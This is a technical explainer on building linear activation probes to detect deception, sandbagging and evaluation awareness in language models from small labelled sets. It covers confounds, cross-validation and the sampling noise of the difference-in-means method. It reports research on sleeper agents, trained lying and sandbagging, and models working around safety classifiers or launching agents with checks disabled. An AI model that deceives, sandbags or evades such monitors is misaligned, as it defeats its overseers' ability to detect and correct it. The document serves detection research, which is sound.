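# Linear probes for behavioural properties: difference-in-means and logistic regression on small labelled sets

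## What a linear probe measures, and why the labelled sets are small

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as input. Safety researchers use probes to detect whether a language model is doing something its written output may not show, such as lying or holding back on a test. They collect transcripts of the model at work, label each one for the behaviour, and record the model's activations as it processes each transcript. They then fit a direction that separates the activations for transcripts with the behaviour from those without it. Fitting the probe takes a few lines of code, but interpreting the result is much harder, especially with only a few dozen labelled transcripts.

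### From a transcript to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long), and every layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. This running vector is the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token, or an average over several tokens, for one input.

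A linear probe turns an activation into a single score. It has one weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the activation, w the weights, b the offset and d the number of dimensions. For a three-dimensional activation (2, 0.4, 1) with weights (0.5, −1, 0.2) and an offset of −0.3, the score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. Many probes then pass the score through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives a value between 0 and 1 that resembles a probability, in this case 0.62. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) writes its probes in this form. Geometrically, the weights are a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far along that direction an activation lies.

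A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of a layer's values can pick out a property, which is narrower than how much information the layer contains about it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they take readings without changing the model. Each layer of an ordinary feed-forward network computes its values from the layer before, so a deep layer cannot contain more information about the input than the input itself. Yet when Alain and Bengio fitted probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error on held-out images fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last block of layers. The network had rearranged information already present in the pixels into a form that a weighted sum could pick out.

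A good probe reading also does not show whether the model uses the direction. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, fitted probes that separated test prompts from real-world prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They then instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe direction to the residual stream restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence to the end of the prompt that suggested real deployment restored 83%. This may not have been a fair test of the probe, since the model was underperforming on instruction and may not have needed any sense of being tested. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that a direction that separates two classes well also drives behaviour.

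Alain and Bengio worked only with images. Later researchers applied the method to language models and to more abstract properties, such as truth. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) traces the work on truth from Burns and colleagues (2023), who searched for truth directions without labels, to Marks and Tegmark (2024), who fitted them with labels. Researchers then built probes for behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic published "defection probes" for sleeper agents, models that its researchers had trained to switch to a dangerous hidden goal when a trigger appeared. Those probes were built from very simple examples, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no.

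### Properties of the model and properties of the text

A *behavioural property* describes what the model is doing in a transcript, as opposed to the topic of the text. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a careful reader could always assign the label from the text alone. McKenzie and colleagues built probes for "high-stakes" interactions, in which the text indicates that significant harm might follow. A reader can judge that from the words, and GPT-4o did most of the labelling.

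The text of a statement is not enough to label it as deceptive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. If developers train a model to claim that the sky is green, the claim is a lie only if the model still believes otherwise. The model may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. Hollinsworth and colleagues constructed a case in which two models deny having the same hidden goal but only one has it, so identical words need opposite labels.

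Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test of ability, raises the same difficulty. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to do badly on mathematics questions in English and normally in every other language. One of its wrong answers may look just like one from a weaker model that cannot solve the problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a red team built models that concealed their abilities. Probes did well compared with methods that use only the model's output, but the red team managed to instil behaviours that produced false positives.

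The third example is evaluation awareness, in which the model treats a task as a test rather than as real use. Researchers usually label it by where the prompt came from. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, took evaluation prompts from benchmarks and deployment prompts from collections of real user queries. These labels describe the text, so what the model is doing has to be inferred. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows how the inference can fail. At every layer, its standard probes classified more than 94% of deployment prompts in benchmark format as evaluations. The probes followed the context only after training on pairs that broke the link between format and context.

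AI laboratories already run probes on live traffic, and the published cases check the content of conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a linear probe on the activations of its Claude models that screens every exchange for harmful material and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. In a month of deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cyber abuse, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Developers can generate examples of harmful requests in bulk, as Anthropic did from written rules for its first generation of classifiers. Examples of a model lying are harder to get, because a developer can write a false sentence without knowing whether the model believes it.

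### Why labels are scarce

Some behaviours rarely occur on their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and launching helper agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of one in 10,000, a researcher would have to search about 200,000 completions to find 20 positive examples, using a monitor good enough to recognise the behaviour. The same monitoring found no sandbagging, so a search for that property would have produced no positive examples.

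Researchers therefore provoke the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who note that models "rarely spontaneously deceive", had models play deception games, put them under instructions or pressure to lie, and had them continue long transcripts in which the assistant had already acted disreputably. Each new example requires at least one run of the model and one judgement about what happened in it, and the judgement can take more work than the run. For their prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues kept only the trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the right answer. For lies instilled by training, they first had to train the models to lie, using about 2,000 synthetic questions per model, and check that the hidden belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. They dropped one model because it would not lie consistently enough.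 They ended up with 40 questions aimed at the hidden behaviour for each of four models, and 50 for the model that sandbagged on mathematics.

Large labelled sets do exist. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, with an estimated labelling error of 0.74%. They reached that size by limiting the training data to falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so that one label holds for every competent model. About three quarters of the rows are existing datasets with a follow-up question attached, and for most of the models they probed, all of the text came from another model. Researchers disagree about whether probes trained on such data can detect a new kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues found that two earlier detectors, one of them an activation probe, fell to about chance on models trained to lie, and that their own probe did only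 somewhat better. Hollinsworth and colleagues report strong results in a similar setting, but their strongest probe is a small transformer that draws on many layers and tokens, which makes it far more flexible than a weighted sum.

A researcher studying a new behaviour in a particular model will therefore probably want examples from that model, but will probably have few. Even a small number can help. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding 32 labelled samples from the setting in which the probes would operate. Studies of evaluation awareness also use moderately sized sets, although labels are comparatively easy to obtain. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) derives its probe directions from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests its probes on 200 examples.

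### Forty transcripts in 4,096 dimensions

In a hypothetical case at the small end of this range, a researcher has 40 transcripts from one model, which was sandbagging in 20 of them and not in the other 20. The researcher records one activation vector of 4,096 numbers for each transcript, and so has about a hundred times more dimensions than examples.

A linear probe here has 4,097 adjustable numbers (the weights and the offset) and only 40 labels to fit. Unless the activations lie in some unusually flat arrangement, a flat boundary can separate *any* 20 of the transcripts from the other 20. There are roughly 138 billion ways to choose those 20, and a perfect probe exists for each, even when the choice is random. A perfect score on the transcripts used for fitting is therefore no evidence about sandbagging. Alain and Bengio likewise warned, for image networks, that a probe's measurements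 are "entirely meaningless" when it has enough features to fit random labels.

The remedy is to score transcripts that were not used to fit the probe. Suppose there are six, three positive (sandbagging) and three negative. The probe gives the positives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the negatives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each positive with each negative makes nine pairs, and the positive has the higher score in seven of them. The exceptions are the positives at 0.6 and 0.4 when paired with the negative at 0.7. The *AUC* is the share of pairs in the right order, here 7/9 or 0.78, with a tie counting as half. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is chance. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic, which plots the share of positives caught against the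 share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. Many papers write AUROC instead.

On a benchmark of evaluation and deployment prompts, the probe that Nguyen and colleagues chose for their main experiments scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length alone. Anthropic's defection probes scored above 0.99 on models trained to defect.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the offset doesn't affect it, and it doesn't show how well the probe would work at any particular threshold. McKenzie and colleagues chose a probe design with an average AUC above 0.95 on their development data. On their test data, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases with the threshold set to flag 1% of the low-stakes ones.

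With so few transcripts, setting some aside permanently for testing is wasteful. *Cross-validation* lets every transcript be used for both fitting and testing. With six transcripts, the researcher sets aside one positive and one negative, fits a probe on the other four, and scores the two. After three rounds, each with a different pair set aside, every transcript has a score from a probe fitted without it. With 40 transcripts, researchers usually run five rounds, each with 32 transcripts for fitting and eight for scoring. The AUC then rests on 400 pairs, but they all come from the same 40 transcripts, so it is far less certain than if it rested on 400 independent comparisons. Cross-validation also does not remove a flaw shared by the whole set. If every sandbagging transcript began with the same instruction to underperform, a probe for that instruction would score very well, because the held-out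 sandbagging transcripts would contain it too.

A researcher with 40 transcripts still has two questions to answer. The first is which direction to fit, because countless directions separate the data without error. Nguyen and colleagues used difference-in-means, which takes the difference between the average activations of the two classes. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) treat as the baseline logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to predict the labels. The second question is how much confidence a high cross-validated AUC justifies, and what a value near 0.5 can rule out.

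## Turning transcripts into labelled activations

Before fitting a probe, the researcher with 40 transcripts has to build a table with 40 rows, 4,096 columns of activations and one column of labels. A mistake in this table will affect the probe, and cross-validation usually won't reveal it.

### Writing the labelling rule

A labelling rule sets how much evidence is enough to count a transcript as an example of the behaviour. For a behavioural property, that evidence often has to come from outside the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if the transcript clearly supports it, if the model asserts it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if the model needed to learn it to do well in training. They applied a strict version of the second test to a set of multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times under neutral conditions and keeping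 it only if the model chose the same letter every time. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer.

For sandbagging, the researcher could similarly label a transcript positive if the model gets the question wrong there but gets it right in at least nine of ten runs where it has no reason to underperform. Strict rules can leave very little data, however. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tried to build a sandbagging set for Google's Gemma 3 models, keeping only questions that a model answered correctly when told to be honest and wrongly when told to underperform. At most one question per model qualified, out of up to 2,000. Kumar suggests that the questions may have been too hard for the smaller models, or the instruction too weak.

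The labelling rule also has to cover borderline cases. For answers to politically sensitive questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues had another model rate its confidence that each answer contained a falsehood, from 0 to 100. They used only answers rated above 90 or below 10. This gives cleaner labels, but the resulting AUC measures performance only on clear cases and would probably be lower if borderline answers were included.

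### What wrong labels cost

Even published datasets can contain many wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated checker on a dataset in which models answer questions about hazardous knowledge. The dataset labels a response as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless phrasings and wrongly under a harmful one. The checker's results differed from the labels for 13% of the transcripts labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. Errors in the answer key are a likely cause, since a model that gives the right answer then appears to be lying. The checker also makes mistakes, so these figures are estimates.

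Simple arithmetic shows the effect on a probe. Let μ₊ be the true average activation of sandbagging transcripts and μ₋ that of the others. Suppose that a share *a* of the transcripts labelled positive are really negative, and a share *b* of those labelled negative are really positive. If the errors are random:

average of labelled positives = (1 − a)μ₊ + aμ₋

average of labelled negatives = (1 − b)μ₋ + bμ₊

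difference = (1 − a − b)(μ₊ − μ₋)

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, or two transcripts out of 20, the difference between the class means shrinks to 80% of its true size. On a dimension where the true averages are 3 and 1, the labelled averages become 2.8 and 1.2, and the gap falls from 2 to 1.6. The direction from one mean to the other stays the same on average. But the random variation between transcripts does not shrink, so the researcher would need at least 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many transcripts to see the difference equally clearly, or about 63 instead of 40.

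Wrong labels among the held-out transcripts lower the measured AUC by the same factor:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUC − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a perfect probe would have a measured AUC of 0.90, and a probe with a true AUC of 0.80 would measure 0.74. If the checker was right about every disputed label in the hazardous-knowledge set, the factor for that set would be 0.53, and a perfect probe would measure about 0.77.

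Systematic labelling errors are more dangerous than random ones because they can raise the probe's score. If a labeller tends to mistake short answers for sandbagging, the probe direction will tilt towards whatever distinguishes short answers. The held-out labels contain the same mistake, so the probe will appear accurate.

### Instructed and unprompted behaviour

The quickest way to get positive examples is to tell the model to misbehave. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) fitted one probe on transcripts with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and another on simple role-play. They then tested probes on more realistic cases, such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealing insider trading, and reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

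The drawback is that every positive transcript contains an instruction that is missing from the negatives, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the behaviour. Kumar gave Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, each once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to give a false answer. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" transcripts, depending on the model, the response still contained the correct answer. For the largest model, the probe's AUC was 1.000 on the transcripts where the model had lied and 0.998 on those where it had not.

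A probe that responded only to actual lies could not have done this. If 29% to 41% of the positive labels are wrong and the negative labels are all correct, the formula above puts such a probe's maximum overall AUC between 0.80 and 0.86. Kumar's probe must have picked up either the instruction itself or an intention to follow it. He thinks the evidence favours the instruction.

Probes fitted on instructed behaviour may also fail when the behaviour comes from training. Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, and trained other models to do so without any instruction. On the instructed model, their own probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Across all the trained models in their study, which also hid other behaviours, the probe's median balanced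 accuracy was 0.65. The probe could detect this kind of secret in the instructed model, so the training probably caused the drop.

A researcher who wants to detect unprompted sandbagging should include transcripts without an instruction to sandbag, at least for testing. One approach is to give the model a reason to underperform without telling it to. Hollinsworth and colleagues did something similar with their hinted questions. They ran each prompt up to 16 times to obtain both an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question, so that a probe could not predict the label from the prompt alone.

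### Matching the two classes

A *confound* is any difference between the positive and negative examples other than the behaviour itself. Probes are fitted using only activations and labels, so the fit will use any difference that predicts the labels. If the held-out examples contain the same difference, the probe scores highly by detecting the confound rather than the behaviour.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for some observations) differently. They took 250 tasks of each type, using a different benchmark for each type, and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. At layer 32 of 40, a logistic-regression probe identified the type of reasoning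 with 100% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation (guessing would give 33.3%). Shuffling the labels almost never produced a score this high (p < 0.0002).

But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, and a probe for the benchmark also reached 100%. The abductive tasks offered two possible answers and the others offered four. Even when the researchers compared only the two benchmarks with four answers, the probe was nearly perfect, which they attribute to differences in vocabulary, syntax and subject matter. The shuffling test could not reveal this problem because it shows that the activations are related to the labels, but not why.

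Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the confound. They used regression to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, subtracted the prediction, and fitted a new probe to what remained. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, and they conclude that format explained the entire separation. But benchmark and reasoning type coincide, so predicting an activation from its benchmark largely amounts to predicting its class average. Subtracting that average leaves all three classes with nearly the same mean, so any real trace of the reasoning type would disappear along with the format. They acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, and this is enough to undermine any claim that the probe had found types of reasoning.

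No correction after the fact can fully separate a behaviour from a confound that always accompanies it, so the researcher has to match the classes when collecting the data. Several studies show how:

- **Length and format.** Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their dataset exactly by label and controlled for length and number of messages.
- **Wording.** Most of their transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. They included honest and deceptive replies to both honest and deceptive answers, so neither "yes" nor "no" reveals the label.
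- **Topic.** Cooney and colleagues paired questions about a model's hidden behaviour with similar questions about behaviours it does not have. They asked a model that hides its belief about the user's gender, for instance, whether it knew the user's age or hair colour.
- **Origin.** Where Hollinsworth and colleagues had a model write its own responses, they also added text that it had not written, so that the probe could not use authorship as a shortcut.

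In the sandbagging example, these steps would still leave one confound. If every positive transcript contains a wrong answer and every negative a right one, a probe that detects only wrong answers will score perfectly. Some of the 20 negatives should therefore be transcripts in which the model tries its best but gets the answer wrong.

The text can also reveal the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When the researchers filtered out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and the model's written reasoning, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. For models they trained to show bias or to sandbag without ever mentioning it, the AUC was 0.58 for bias (compared with 0.74 on unfiltered transcripts) and 0.51 for sandbagging (compared with 0.89).

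The filtering results are direct evidence that the probes relied on revealing text. The results for the trained models are harder to interpret, because a model trained to give wrong answers may not represent itself as holding back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used models trained to imitate a weaker one and says that they "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the written reasoning and obtained AUCs of 0.90 or more on five of eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. The AUC was only 0.63 on the model that sandbagged in mathematics, but it rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. These probes were larger and non-linear, so the results show that activations can contain this information, but not that a linear probe would find it.

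### Choosing the tokens and the layers

A 500-token transcript has 500 activations at every layer, and the researcher usually needs only one. EleutherAI's post *attention probes* lists the usual options, which are to fit the probe on individual tokens, average over several, or use only the last. It also proposes learning how much weight to give each token, but it is hard to fit the extra parameters with only a few dozen examples.

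Sahoo and colleagues took activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Kumar used the last token of the response, by which point the answer was fixed. Averaging over the response covers the whole answer but can dilute a signal that appears in only a few tokens.

Another option is to ask the model about its answer. Cooney and colleagues added the question "Did you lie in the last message?" and recorded the activation where the model replied yes or no. The wording had a modest effect overall. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for this question and 0.79 when they asked whether the model had been honest or whether its answer was truthful. The effect could be much larger for individual models. On DeepSeek-V3.2, asking about honesty instead of lying lowered balanced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.73.

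Hollinsworth and colleagues supplied the reply themselves, scoring the transcript once with "Yes" and once with "No" and taking the difference. For a linear probe this gives

(w·x_yes + b) − (w·x_no + b) = w·(x_yes − x_no)

where w·x is the weighted sum of the activation. The offset cancels, and so does any part of the activation that is the same after both replies. This removes some of the influence of topic and style, since both versions share the same transcript.

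The researcher also has to score transcripts the same way when setting a threshold and when applying it. When Cooney and colleagues reproduced the work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens but applied it to scores averaged over whole responses. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive role-play responses caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 96% to 73.2%.

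Hollinsworth and colleagues used six layers, spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one, because probes there already had AUCs above 0.98 and he suspected that they were detecting the system prompt.

The layer can also affect how well a probe works under new conditions. On the largest Gemma 3 model, Kumar's probe at layer 27 fell to an average AUC of 0.485 when he told the model to answer in styles such as a pirate's or a robot's. A probe at layer 34, also fitted without any styled examples, averaged about 0.92. Kumar presents more varied training data as the remedy for the collapse, but at layer 34, adding training examples in four styles raised the average on four other styles only from 0.921 to 0.983. Trying many layers and reporting only the best one inflates the score.

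### Standardising and keeping records

Some dimensions of the residual stream vary over a much wider range than others. Researchers often *standardise* each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If one dimension has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 across the training transcripts, a held-out value of 9 becomes (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5.

The researcher must calculate the averages and standard deviations from the training transcripts alone, and recalculate them in every round of cross-validation. Otherwise the held-out transcripts influence their own scores, which new transcripts could not do. The effect is usually small for these statistics, but it can be large for steps that use the labels, such as keeping only the dimensions on which the classes differ most.

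Each row of the table also needs a record of its question, system prompt and scenario, so that related transcripts can stay in the same fold. Cooney and colleagues went further with their set of instructed lies, using different system prompts and questions for tuning and evaluation. They tuned their detectors' settings on ten honest and ten lie-inducing prompts, and evaluated the detectors on 64 others of each kind.

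### Checking for confounds

A *text baseline* is a classifier that receives only the words of the transcript. It should receive all the text the model received. If it scores as well as the probe on the same folds, the activations have added nothing measurable. Kumar's text baseline, which used word frequencies, scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, far below his probes. It presumably received only the responses, because the system prompts would have revealed every label. The gap therefore does not rule out that the probes were detecting the system prompt.

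A weak baseline can also make a probe look better than it is. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a classifier on the number of answer options alone and reported an accuracy of 33.3%. The number of options identifies every abductive task, so a working classifier should get all 250 of those right and half of the other 500, for an accuracy of 66.7%. The gap suggests that something went wrong with the baseline. With only 40 transcripts, a word-frequency classifier may fail for lack of data. A language model that reads each transcript and rates how suspicious it looks is a stricter comparison, because it needs no training examples. In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues with agents that had hidden side tasks, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, while the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions reached 0.977.

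Matching key words between the classes also tests whether a probe relies on the text. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the remaining text led the probes to usually score non-malicious requests as more malicious than the malicious ones.

A *length baseline* needs no fitting. Suppose three sandbagging answers have 120, 150 and 210 tokens, and three honest ones have 180, 240 and 260. The sandbagging answer is shorter in eight of the nine sandbagging-honest pairs, so length alone gives an AUC of 0.89. A probe that scored 0.90 on these transcripts would give no evidence that it detects anything beyond length.

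The last check is to fit a probe at the embedding layer, where the model has converted tokens into vectors but has not yet processed them. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, fitted probes for positive and negative sentiment on the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Accuracy on held-out prompts was already 100% at the embedding layer, even though the test adjectives did not appear in training, because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive, "not wonderful" counted as negative, and no single word determined the label. Accuracy was then 50% at the embedding layer and reached 100% by layer 8, which indicates that the model had combined the words.

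This check works only if the researcher averages over the tokens, as Leung did. At the embedding layer, the last token's activation contains no information about the other tokens. If every prompt ends with the same words, that activation is identical in every transcript, and the probe can do no better than chance. Sahoo and colleagues used the last token of a uniform prompt, and their accuracy was near chance in the early layers even though the benchmark determined every label.

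## Difference-in-means: how it works and how sampling noise affects it

With 40 labelled activations, the simplest way to get a probe direction is to subtract one class's average activation from the other's. The method has no settings to tune and takes almost no computation. But each average comes from only 20 transcripts, and small errors in thousands of dimensions can add up to more than the true difference between the classes.

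### The algorithm

Difference-in-means has four steps:

1. Average the activations of the positive transcripts, dimension by dimension, to get μ̂₊. (The hat marks an estimate of the true average μ₊.)
2. Average the negative transcripts in the same way to get μ̂₋.
3. Subtract to get the weights: w = μ̂₊ − μ̂₋.
4. Score each new activation x as w·x, and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. A common choice is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

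In a two-dimensional example, three sandbagging transcripts have activations (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), and three honest ones have (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 1), and the weights are their difference, (2, 1). The point halfway between the averages is (3, 1.5), so the threshold is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1.5 = 7.5. A new transcript with activation (4, 1) scores 9, so the probe flags it as sandbagging.

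### What the method ignores

Difference-in-means uses only the class averages and ignores the *within-class covariance*, the matrix Σ that describes how much each dimension varies among transcripts with the same label and which dimensions vary together. If the class averages are far apart on some dimension, that dimension gets a large weight even if it is very noisy.

A formula for the AUC shows what this can cost. Suppose the activations in each class follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, with the same covariance Σ but different means, and let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the true difference. Take the score of a random positive transcript and subtract the score of a random negative one. The result is also Gaussian, with mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, where wᵀΣw is the variance of the scores within one class. The AUC is the chance that the result is above zero:

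AUC = Φ( w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw) )

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.98. *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (Bianco, Boente and Pardo-Fernández, 2024) derives a more general version in which the two classes can have different covariances. It also shows that when the covariances are equal, weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ give the highest possible AUC.

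Suppose the class means differ by 2 on one dimension, where the standard deviation within each class is 4, and by 1 on a second, independent dimension, where it is 0.5. With enough data, difference-in-means gives weights of (2, 1). Then w·δ is 5, the variance of the scores is 4 × 16 + 1 × 0.25 = 64.25, and the AUC is Φ(0.44) = 0.67. Adding the noisy first dimension makes the probe much worse, since the second alone would give an AUC of 0.92, and the best weights on both dimensions would give 0.93.

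Standardising each dimension first would recover nearly all of this loss, but it does not correct for correlations between dimensions. Multiplying the weights by the inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, would correct for them and bring the method closer to logistic regression, but 40 transcripts are too few to estimate an invertible 4,096-by-4,096 covariance matrix.

Ignoring the covariance can also be an advantage. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, consider a model that represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not perpendicular. If the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements, it cancels out of the difference in means, which then points along the truth direction. Logistic regression learns a direction tilted away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. The tilt may improve accuracy on similar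 data, but it makes the direction a worse estimate of how the model represents truth.

### What the difference in means guarantees

In a blog post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose proved three theorems relating the difference in means to other linear probes. The theorems apply to predictors of the form η(x) = β·x + α and to convex loss functions that never increase when a positive example's score rises or a negative example's score falls. The logistic loss meets these conditions. Belrose calls a predictor *admissible* if its expected loss is strictly lower than that of the best constant predictor, which gives every transcript the same score.

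The first theorem is that every admissible predictor satisfies β·δ > 0, meaning that its weights lie less than 90 degrees from the true difference in means. Suppose instead that β·δ is zero or negative, so that positives score no higher on average than negatives. Because the loss is convex, replacing each score with its class average cannot increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, since this raises the positives' score and lowers the negatives', or leaves both unchanged. The result is a constant predictor that does at least as well as the original, so the original was not admissible.

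The second theorem is the converse. If β·δ > 0, then cβ·x + α is admissible for some positive scale c and some offset α. This is because a small step from the best constant predictor in the direction β reduces the loss at a rate proportional to β·δ.

Half of all possible directions satisfy β·δ > 0, so beating a constant predictor is very easy. Even a direction 89 degrees from δ can do it and still be almost useless as a detector.

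The two theorems also imply that no linear predictor beats a constant when the class means are equal, because δ is then zero and no β can satisfy β·δ > 0. If the means differ at all, β = δ satisfies the condition, so some linear predictor beats a constant. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from a model's representations, proves that equal class means are necessary and sufficient for no linear predictor to beat a constant, for any number of classes and any convex loss. This result matters when a probe finds nothing.

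*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the condition concerns expected loss and does not force every linear score to have an AUC of 0.5. Suppose four out of five positives score 1 and the fifth scores −4, while four out of five negatives score −1 and the fifth scores 4. Both classes average zero, but the positive scores higher in 16 of the 25 positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.64. With Gaussian classes, however, w·δ = 0 makes the AUC exactly 0.5.

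Belrose's third theorem concerns additive edits, which replace an activation x with x + au, where u is a unit vector and a is the strength of the edit. Suppose a researcher wants to raise the model's internal score for a concept but does not know the weights β behind that score. The researcher has only labels, which may be noisy or describe a slightly different concept, and assumes that the model's predictor is admissible for them. Under this assumption, u = δ/|δ| gives the best worst case. Editing along δ always raises the score, although the change may be very small. Any other direction points away from δ or has a component perpendicular to it. For any perpendicular component, some admissible predictor has a large weight in the opposite direction, so the edit would lower its score.

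This result is about editing and does not show that δ is the best direction for classification. In the two-dimensional example above, δ was the safest direction for an edit but gave an AUC of 0.67 when 0.93 was possible. Two related results are also about editing. Another EleutherAI post, from *LEACE*'s developers, shows that when the classes are balanced and the labels are known, the smallest edit that removes all linear information about a concept shifts every positive by −δ/2 and every negative by +δ/2. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that adding the mean difference to negative activations brings them closer to their positive counterparts, in mean squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. Belrose notes that difference-in-means probes also work well when the data change, but leaves a theoretical explanation to future work.

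### Sampling noise with 40 transcripts

These theorems use the true class means, which the researcher has to estimate. If a dimension has variance 1 within a class, the average of 20 independent transcripts has an error variance of 1/20. Subtracting the two class averages adds their error variances, giving 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.32. This is small in any one dimension, but every dimension contributes. The squared length of the total error is on average

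trace(Σ) × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative transcripts, and trace(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions.

Suppose that each of the 4,096 dimensions has variance 1, the dimensions are independent, and the class means are 4 standard deviations apart. If the researcher knew δ exactly, the AUC would be Φ(4/√2) = 0.998. But the expected squared length of the error in the estimated difference is 4,096 × 0.1 = 409.6, so its length is about 20.2, roughly five times that of the true difference.

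In so many dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to δ. By Pythagoras, the fitted direction therefore has a length of about √(16 + 409.6) = 20.6. The cosine of its angle to the true direction is about 4/20.6 = 0.19, which means an angle of 79 degrees. For new transcripts,

expected AUC ≈ Φ(0.19 × 4/√2) = Φ(0.55) = 0.71

The drop from 0.998 to 0.71 comes entirely from error in estimating the means. In five-fold cross-validation, each probe is fitted on 16 transcripts per class, so the expected AUC drops slightly further, to 0.69.

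On the 40 transcripts used to fit this probe, the average scores of the two classes are about 21 within-class standard deviations apart, compared with 0.78 on new transcripts. The gap on the fitting data would be about 20 standard deviations even if the classes had identical true means.

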